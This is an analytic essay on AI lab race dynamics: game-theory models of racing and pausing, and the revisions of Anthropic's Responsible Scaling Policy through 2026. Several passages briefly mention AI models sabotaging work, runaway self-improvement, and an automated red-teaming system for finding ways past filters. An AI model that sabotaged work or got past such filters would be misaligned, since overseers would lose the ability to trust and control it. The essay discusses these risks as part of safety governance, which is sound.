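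If all capabilities are public, the team in front wins, and its safety level depends on its lead Δ over the second team. It sets s at Δ/e, just low enough that the second team doesn't find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
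|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every case compared, teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. They then choose a moderate level of safety, whereas a team that knows it has a close rival has the strongest reason to cut corners. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot to who wins. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

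Armstrong and colleagues did not study promises, but their formulas can be used to test one. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and neither places any value on the other's success (e = 1). Without a promise, the leader sets its safety level equal to its capability lead, Δ, and the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ. If the leader instead binds itself to total safety, the follower will choose a safety level just under 1 − Δ and win, because the leader's success is worth nothing to it. The chance of disaster is then roughly Δ.

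With a lead of 0.1, the leader's promise of total safety cuts the chance of disaster from 90% to 10%, but the leader loses the race. With a lead of 0.8, the same promise raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 80%, because the follower has to be extremely reckless to win and prefers that to losing. The effect depends heavily on enmity (e). At e = 0.5, the follower gives up once the lead exceeds 0.5, so a leader that far ahead can promise total safety and win.

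The finding about information seems to conflict with the case for verification because the two rest on different models. In the model behind the finding, teams choose once, so learning that a rival is close affects only how hard they race. In the repeated game, a lab can respond to what it learns, so being visible discourages cheating. An inspection scheme would probably reveal both how a lab behaves and how capable its models are, and revealing capabilities could do harm if labs have no agreement to enforce.

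### Who pauses when firms can respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety knowledge, which neither firm controls, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm's capability does not exceed safety knowledge. Once it does, both firms face a chance of disaster that tends to grow with the gap, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

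Until then, each firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Both firms therefore earn more when they advance together. The firms care only about profit, and development itself costs nothing.

*Racing* here means going at full speed in all circumstances. *Pacing* depends on the firms' positions relative to each other and to safety. If the firms are level with each other and with safety, both advance at rate g. If they are level with each other but somewhat ahead of safety, both pause until it catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to draw level, while the leader either waits for it or first extends its lead a little and then waits. If safety is too far behind, waiting would take so long that the leader races forever even under pacing.

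Which behaviour is stable depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety line as valuable as it actually is. There are two cutoffs:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β):** racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone, and permanent joint pacing from the safety line is not.
- **Between the cutoffs:** racing and pacing are both equilibria.
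- **Above (1 − g)α:** pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is smaller than this, the firms are better off racing, though the public might prefer that they pace, so they have no dilemma that a promise could solve. If they also discount future profits steeply enough, both always race in this case, even when they can base their behaviour on the entire history of play.

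The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival never slows down. Such a firm loses part of its lead by slowing, so slowing is worthwhile only at a higher hazard. Above the cutoff, a leader gains from pacing briefly even if the rival uses that time to catch up.

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, between the two cutoffs, so firms could either pace or race. A firm with a small lead over a rival that always races would earn 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit flow by racing immediately, compared with 0.3396 by pacing until the rival caught up and then racing. This small difference is enough to keep both firms racing, even though both would do better if they both paced.

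The middle region resembles an assurance game, and a credible promise could move the firms from the bad equilibrium to the good one. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience make pacing easier to sustain. A higher hazard helps because the firms lose their own profits in a disaster. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would pace in more cases.

In the model, secrecy also weakens restraint. If a firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed time before deployment, the firm can race secretly during that time and build a lead that its rival can never close. With the numbers above, a constant hazard of 0.9 beyond the safety line and a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.40. Racing is worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately and 0.417 if it never notices, so pacing survives only up to a maximum delay. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay,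 while below the lower cutoff it cannot survive even if the rival notices immediately.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company. This commitment differs from a promise to hold back a model. It makes restraint safer for the other firm, and a firm gives up little by making it if both intended to pace their development anyway.

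### Racing for a prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much rivalry might speed up AI development. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs devotes 5% of its computing power to safety, chooses a share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any one lab destroys what all of them stand to gain.

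The labs also compete for a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5, so a lab that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive at the same time wins the prize 55% of the time.

A lab decides how fast to go by comparing what it gains from arriving a month earlier with the hazard that one more month of delay would remove. Delay reduces the hazard because safety knowledge has more time to accumulate, though it also lengthens the exposure to dangerous models. If one rule bound all three labs, they would accept an additional month of delay whenever it cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is simply the monthly discount rate. With N labs, discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, and a contest sensitivity κ, a racing lab instead requires

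Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

For three labs this is about 8.3 points, 33 times as much. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points and the contest for 7.5. The remaining 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
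| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the contest sensitivity so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. How hard labs race is therefore an input to the model, and the output is how far that is from what they would jointly prefer. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and a racing lab's threshold for accepting delay is about 7 times the common one rather than 33 times. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, or takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no contest sensitivity would lead racing labs to spend half their computing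 power on research.

Gan also considers a single lab that commits to the common-rule pace while the other two remain free. The rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This 18-point drop is 27% of the reduction that a rule binding everyone would achieve. It is still a large benefit from one company's promise, but by the model's formulas that company arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1%.

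Audits reduce the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside evaluation and board oversight. It doesn't limit speed, so in the model each lab gains as much from going faster as it did before. Suppose audits led every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. Racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, taking the computing power from customers, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, it would be 4%.

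So audits can make a race safer without making it slower. This result depends partly on Gan's acknowledged assumption that each lab chooses one research share for the whole period. A lab in this model can't slow down on condition that others do, or speed up to punish one that cheats, so a voluntary pledge on speed is bound to fail. Firms can respond to each other in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where audits might help sustain a slower pace by revealing breaches sooner. The labs would need to have agreed on a pace, and the findings would have to reach their competitors, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

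In the model, labs would also slow to the common-rule pace on their own if every lab immediately published all its findings about capability, because nobody could get ahead. Gan treats this as an ideal case, since real labs publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who read what they publish.

### Which game are the labs in?

People in the industry usually describe their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the term in July 2026, after more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. The signatories wrote that competitive pressure prevents any lab from slowing down alone.

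Holden Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, had rejected the description in February. He argued that some companies not far behind the frontier would see another lab's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. A pause would encourage them and probably help them raise money and recruit staff.

This doesn't by itself rule out a prisoner's dilemma. In version 1 of the two-lab game, Birch also sees Alder's restraint as an opportunity, which is why it releases. Karnofsky's point is stronger if the rival would turn down even a joint pause. If Birch is slightly behind, a joint pause might fix it in second place and give it 1 instead of 6, which is less than the 2 it gets if both release. The condition for repeated restraint then becomes δ^k ≥ (8 − 1)/(8 − 2), or 7/6, which no amount of patience can satisfy. Alder can't deter Birch by threatening to race, because Birch prefers a race to a joint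 pause.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find room for a similar case. They model two states that can race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. Four situations can arise, depending mainly on how costly the states consider a catastrophe and how far apart they are:

- **Safe harmony:** both states pause.
- **Preemption:** both race, as in a prisoner's dilemma. This is likeliest when they are nearly level.
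- **Trust:** each prefers to pause if the other will, as in an assurance game.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

The last of these is close to what Karnofsky feared, although it concerns states and its leader pauses willingly. Roussel and colleagues also find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible has the same effect, because neither side can then be sure that a sprint would succeed.

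A rival that speeds up during a pause may still be willing to cooperate. In the pacing equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh, the firm behind races until it draws level, then slows down. At first, an observer couldn't tell whether the rival was catching up before joining a pause or trying to win. The leader has to decide how much of its lead it is willing to lose before it finds out which the rival is doing.

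More evidence came in September 2026, seven months after Karnofsky wrote, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower progress whenever safeguards can't keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported him, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs took these positions within nine hours.

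The statements suggest that the leading labs prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but they would have that preference in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. In both versions of the two-lab game, each lab does better if the other holds back, whatever it does itself, so even a lab that intends to release has a reason to praise restraint. Karnofsky was also talking about companies behind the frontier, and four leaders can't speak for those.

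The labs' actions are better evidence, and so far they are mixed. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* reported that the proposals for slowing down depend on cooperation between the companies and to some extent on regulation, although any leading lab could in theory slow down whenever it liked. Amodei did commit Anthropic, without waiting for others, to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. Both companies were willing to move early on openness, where a lab gives up little by going first, but they wanted others to join them before slowing down, which would mean giving up much more. Labs in either game might behave this way, so this evidence doesn't show which game they are in.

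Some of the factors that Askell and colleagues identified also favor mutual restraint, while others work against it. The security incidents of 2026 made the danger of all labs racing more obvious, and outside evaluators could build trust. But the leading labs are close together, which increases what each would gain by pressing ahead while another holds back, and open-weight models from China are catching up. A lab may be in an assurance game with one competitor, where each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, and have nothing to offer another competitor in return for restraint.

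A lab that can't tell which game it is in takes the greatest risk by making an unconditional promise. It gets a payoff of 6 if the rival wants assurance, but 0 if the rival would rather race. If the lab instead promises to hold for as long as others visibly do the same, it still gets 6 in the first case, and in the second it limits the damage to the periods before it notices. However, the lab's safety then depends on how accurately it can see what its rivals are doing, and on how honestly it judges them when it would like to launch.

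## What did Anthropic commit to, and what did it withdraw?

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to hold back any model that was too dangerous for its safeguards, largely regardless of what rivals did. In February 2026, it revised the policy to withdraw that commitment and add commitments that depend partly on what other labs do. The policy reached its ninth version in July 2026.

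### The promise of 2023

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training or hold the model back until they were.

To support the promise, Anthropic had to run a full set of tests, specified in advance, every three months. The tests had to include a sixfold margin so that they would give warning well before a larger model crossed the threshold.

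A year later Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the tasks listed for testing autonomy without amending the policy. Some of its tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way to track its compliance.

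### Looser procedures around the same promise

Anthropic introduced this flexibility in Version 2.0 of its policy on 15 October 2024. It kept its commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but changed many of the rules for deciding what was dangerous and which safeguards were adequate. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the main changes.

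| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between full tests | Three months | Six months of accumulated improvements, or a fourfold increase in effective computing power |
| Form of the evidence | Tests specified in advance | An argued case that the model is far enough below the threshold |
| Allowance for future progress | A sixfold margin | An informal estimate |
| A model that can copy itself and survive unaided | Stronger safeguards follow automatically | More testing follows |
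| Safeguards at the third level, ASL-3 | Specific measures | A standard to reach by whatever measures work |

At least two of the four lapses would not have been lapses under the new rules. Anthropic made the changes because the three-month deadline had led teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods, and because tests fixed in advance could miss new dangers as well as raise false alarms. Version 2.0 was also stricter in some ways. It added a threshold for models that significantly speed up AI research and brought internal critics and outside experts into the assessments.

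Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2, in May, changed a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees able to steal a model's weights. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level was many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a widely shared way around the filters than from theft.

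The sequence looks a little like the self-torturer's, because each step had a sensible justification and the policy became easier to satisfy. The comparison is limited, since Anthropic was also adding thresholds and left its central promise in place throughout.

By early 2026 that promise had become hard to apply. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. On 10 February Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised a few months earlier.

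### Two columns

Version 3.0 replaced the whole policy two weeks later, on 24 February. For each of four thresholds, Anthropic now gives a plan of measures that it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and recommendations that it believes would keep catastrophic risk low if the entire industry followed them. It aspires to follow the recommendations but will not commit to doing so if other companies don't.

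| What the model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams make new weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses of the model, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which probably requires much stronger security |
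| Sabotage work in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that the models won't do this |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Attempt ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, assess alignment and report the results | Make strong arguments that hostile states, company insiders and the models themselves won't cause a catastrophe |

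Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will also meet the recommended standard for known weapons and for sabotage. It makes no such forecast about new weapons. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry in good practice but declines to guarantee that AI this advanced will be safe. Its plans therefore differ most from the recommendations for the most powerful models, where the old rule would have mattered most.

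Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that society cares about the total risk from all developers, and that if one of them paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible companies would also lose their ability to do safety research. The developer that paused would be in the position of the lab that holds alone in the two-lab game. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

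### When rivals oblige Anthropic to wait

Part of the duty to delay remains in Appendix A, which sets out commitments for three situations, two of which involve a *highly capable* model. In version 3.0, this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic will do | Duty to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
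| Anthropic leads: it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all of them can argue convincingly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge | Yes, until it does so |
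| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The commitment that applies when Anthropic is in the lead comes closest to the old rule, since it sets a standard for the company's own model. But the duty starts only if there is clear evidence, while a change in Anthropic's beliefs is enough to end it. If a competitor catches up during the delay, Anthropic may go ahead with a model that is no safer than before.

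Anthropic's duty to wait until it matches competitors' strong safety measures applies only if "all" competitors with highly capable models have such measures. Suppose three other labs have highly capable models, but only two can show that theirs are under control. Anthropic could launch without first matching those two, though it would still have to try to copy any affordable safeguard that was clearly better than its own.

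Anthropic has no duty to delay when several labs are close together and at least one is careless, the situation it gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. It also has no duty to delay when the evidence about competitors is unclear. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement. Neither duty to delay covers a model that could help make weapons but could not speed up research in this way, although Anthropic's plan still calls for filters.

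In those cases, the plan, a duty to explain the decision publicly, and management's judgement remain. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, normally decide whether to proceed. If their argument rests largely on marginal risk, they also need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. In that case, they must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

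Version 3.1, in April, added a reminder that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states in the preface to Appendix A that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where none of the three situations applies. A lab without any policy is equally free to pause, so these statements are better evidence of what Anthropic is inclined to do than of a commitment.

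### Goals, reports and reviewers

Anthropic replaced the old rule with three practices. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic wants the roadmap to be a "forcing function", something that makes people do work they would otherwise put off, and counts this effect among the successes of its earlier policy. Alder's rule had a similar effect on its engineers, but missing a roadmap goal doesn't delay anything, so the pressure has to come from embarrassment and from colleagues. Anthropic also says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it.

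The goals have produced some work. By 2 April Anthropic had launched its planned security projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed ones. For the red-teaming goal it met in October, Anthropic built an automated system for finding ways past its filters and compared the results with those of bug bounties on its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September. This is progress, but Anthropic chose goals it thought it could reach, so meeting one early doesn't show that goals work as well as the threat of a delay.

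Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. In each report, it must describe the dangers, the evidence and the safeguards, disclose when a model poses significant absolute risk even if its marginal risk is small, and explain whether the models' benefits justify the risks. Under the old policy, managers had to decide whether to go ahead by checking whether the safeguards met the required standard. They now weigh risks against benefits and publish their reasoning, which is much closer to a case-by-case decision.

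External review, which Anthropic called an experiment, is meant to check that reasoning. Reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the report and have 30 days to comment publicly. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. The policy requires a review only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out so much that the public can't judge its conclusions, and Anthropic can act before the review is finished.

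### A threshold under revision

The later amendments mostly concern these reports and the thresholds behind them. Version 3.2, on 29 April, gave the Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, on 26 May, rewrote the threshold for new weapons. A model now has to substitute for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit, which sounds harder than the earlier requirement of significantly helping such a team. But the weapon now only has to be comparable to COVID-19, whereas before it had to be far worse.

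Version 3.4, on 8 July, required Anthropic to disclose in general terms what it removes from the public reports. It also changed who inside the company receives the complete reports, which now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance, as version 3.0 had promised. Anthropic wanted to protect sensitive information as it grew. But it had also counted on employees to object if a public report hid too much, and fewer of them can now compare the public report with the complete one.

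The threshold for automated AI research changed most. In version 3.4, Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress could become twice as fast for reasons that probably include the automation of research. "Twice as fast" means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective scale grows ninefold, so two years' progress would multiply it by about 81 (9 × 9).

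Even a doubling doesn't count unless the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. If progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools but stays constant with them, the threshold isn't met, even though the tools are making a dramatic difference. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, and that this had proved difficult to define.

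Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) says METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the Risk Report. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

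On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. As Zinner explains, it based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and a day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. There is good reason to count expectations, because by the time tests of finished models show faster progress, the research that produced those models is already over. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, because Anthropic has not said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

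The announcement would have had different consequences under version 2.2 of the policy, which required a set of safeguards before Anthropic could further train or deploy a model that dramatically accelerated AI development. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to carry out its own plan for this threshold and report on its progress. Appendix A might also require a delay, but only with strong evidence about competitors. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites Dario Amodei's view that US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Zinner found nothing newer than the August report on Anthropic's policy page, so version 3.4 was apparently still current in mid-November.

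The episode also tested external review. METR could publicly disagree with Anthropic. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a wider study published on the same day as the review, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Outside readers therefore have METR's assessment as well as Anthropic's, but little of the evidence.

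On 30 November Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and Amodei said that it would wait longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and described it as a choice to meet a higher standard. Anthropic has therefore paused unilaterally since giving up its general promise to do so, which counts against the view that only the promise could have made it wait. But the delay is voluntary, so the company can decide when to end it.

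### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics and defenders agree that Anthropic dropped its general commitment to hold back dangerous models, but they disagree about whether it was free to do so. The published wording partly supports each side.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Most readers would take that as a promise, and Anthropic published it nine months before the withdrawal. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the previous policy had applied "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. That slightly overstates the old promise, since the 2023 and 2024 versions made exceptions for dangerous conduct by others.

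In Anthropic's favor, it had publicly amended the policy three times before the rewrite, and it says it always intended the policy to be a living document. It also announced the withdrawal before the situation it feared had arisen. Changing a rule openly is different from secretly launching a model that the rule forbids. But even if Anthropic had the right to amend the policy, people who acted on the promise while it stood may still have a legitimate complaint.

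In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi, 2026), AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke important promises that others had relied on. He says this made it harder to trust the company later, and harder for labs and governments to trust each other. He also thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance. In his view, walking back a promise does harm even if it was never a hard commitment and the reasons for dropping it are strong.

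Anthropic's published statements are easier to establish than what people were told in private, but the company clearly knew that its reputation attracted staff. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) quotes Amodei as writing in November that many recruits had joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. Amodei asks such recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, so that those companies will copy it. He doesn't mention the scaling policy, so the passage makes it plausible that people relied on the old promise but doesn't show how many did.

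Defenders of the change point to the policy's purpose, which Anthropic described in 2024 as offering an example that other companies might draw on. As Mowshowitz summarises the company's explanation of version 3.0, the policy prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and California and New York then adopted the idea in law, but it did not produce agreement about how dangerous the models were, and governments moved slowly. On this account, the promise was meant to lead to rules for everyone, and when those did not follow, Anthropic would have achieved little by keeping it alone. Amodei's November essay fits this reading, since he called for applying roughly the rule Anthropic withdrew to the whole industry, by blocking the training or deployment of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

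A company can make a binding promise in order to set an example, and the example is more persuasive if the company keeps the promise. Mowshowitz considered version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and concluded that everything depends on trust, since Anthropic can change the contents at any time. He cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that Anthropic's experiment in governing itself has largely failed if it doesn't meet its own recommendations for the industry, at least while it leads.

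The argument resumed in October, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the abandoned commitments in a list of complaints about the company. Amodei answered with decisions he considered sacrifices, including unusually aggressive filtering of biological questions and a delay to the model Mythos, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi). Those decisions are evidence of how Anthropic's present leaders tend to act, but they don't address the complaint about the abandoned commitments, which were meant to let people predict the company's behaviour without judging its leaders' character.

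Holden Karnofsky, who helped frame the original idea of if-then commitments, argued inside Anthropic for withdrawing them. He was not at the company when it made them. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky now thinks that specific commitments were the wrong strategy from the start and that a lab does better by setting ambitious goals.

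## Are fixed safety rules too rigid?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues against Anthropic's old policy partly because of competition, but also because a lab can rarely write a good rule for a situation it will face years later. A rigid commitment guards against bad decisions if the lab foresaw the situation correctly, but otherwise it makes good decisions harder. He also argues that a bad rule does harm well before it blocks a release.

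Karnofsky would judge a policy by how much risk it removes for a given amount of "business pain". He expects that when a rule is very burdensome but provides little protection, staff will follow its wording while neglecting its purpose, and people who used to tolerate safety work will turn against it. He works for Anthropic and had pushed for the change for about a year, so he is not neutral, but there is outside evidence relevant to several of his claims.

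### Thresholds that prove ambiguous

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards although it had not determined whether the model needed them. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. He now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold that models would reach early enough for labs to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed.

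The largest public trial of this kind helps explain the difficulty. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The only laboratory training they received was in safety.

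Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The group with models did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

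So the models may have slightly reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them. The threshold was significant help to people with a basic technical background, and that range doesn't show whether the models met it. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

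The results were also out of date when they appeared in February 2026. Participants had mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 earlier in February. Anthropic says it supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" (one with physical laboratory work) and calls the results ambiguous, but it doesn't name the trial. An industry body that Anthropic helped to found partly funded the work of Hong and colleagues. But six days after their results came out, Karnofsky described the results of the trial he mentioned as forthcoming, so he may have meant a different one.

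Written tests had produced much more alarming results. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 beat 94% of virology experts at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. If a rule written in 2023 had based its threshold on such questions, models would have crossed it by then. If the rule had required a clear improvement in laboratory results, the trial that summer would not have shown that models had crossed it. The people who chose the test would therefore have determined the outcome, probably without knowing it.

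The problem has since reappeared at a higher threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the same verdict on a later model depended mostly on exercises with human experts. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. By then Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, so the old rule's penalties can't explain the uncertainty.

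Some rules still work when the evidence is ambiguous. A lab can promise to act whenever it can't rule out danger, and Anthropic followed such a rule in May 2025. This was practical because the new filters needed only moderate extra computing power and the company judged the overall cost of the safeguards reasonable. Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold matters far more when the rule requires the lab to stop work for a year.

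### How much a noisy test can justify

A simple example shows how the cost of the response changes the answer. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, the results would on average be:

| Test result | Dangerous | Safe | Chance that such a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 18 | 8/26, or about 31% |
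| Not flagged | 2 | 72 | 2/74, or about 3% |

Most of the flagged models are safe, even though the test is right 80% of the time, because there are nine times as many safe models to begin with. Let D be the cost of delaying a model and H the harm that the delay avoids if the model is dangerous. Pausing every flagged model is worthwhile if

(8/26) × H > D, or H > 3.25 × D.

If the required response is a cheap filter, D is small and almost any serious danger meets the condition. If the response is a pause of several years, D is very large, and the harm avoided has to exceed 3.25 times D. The same test result can therefore justify the safeguards of May 2025 without justifying a long pause.

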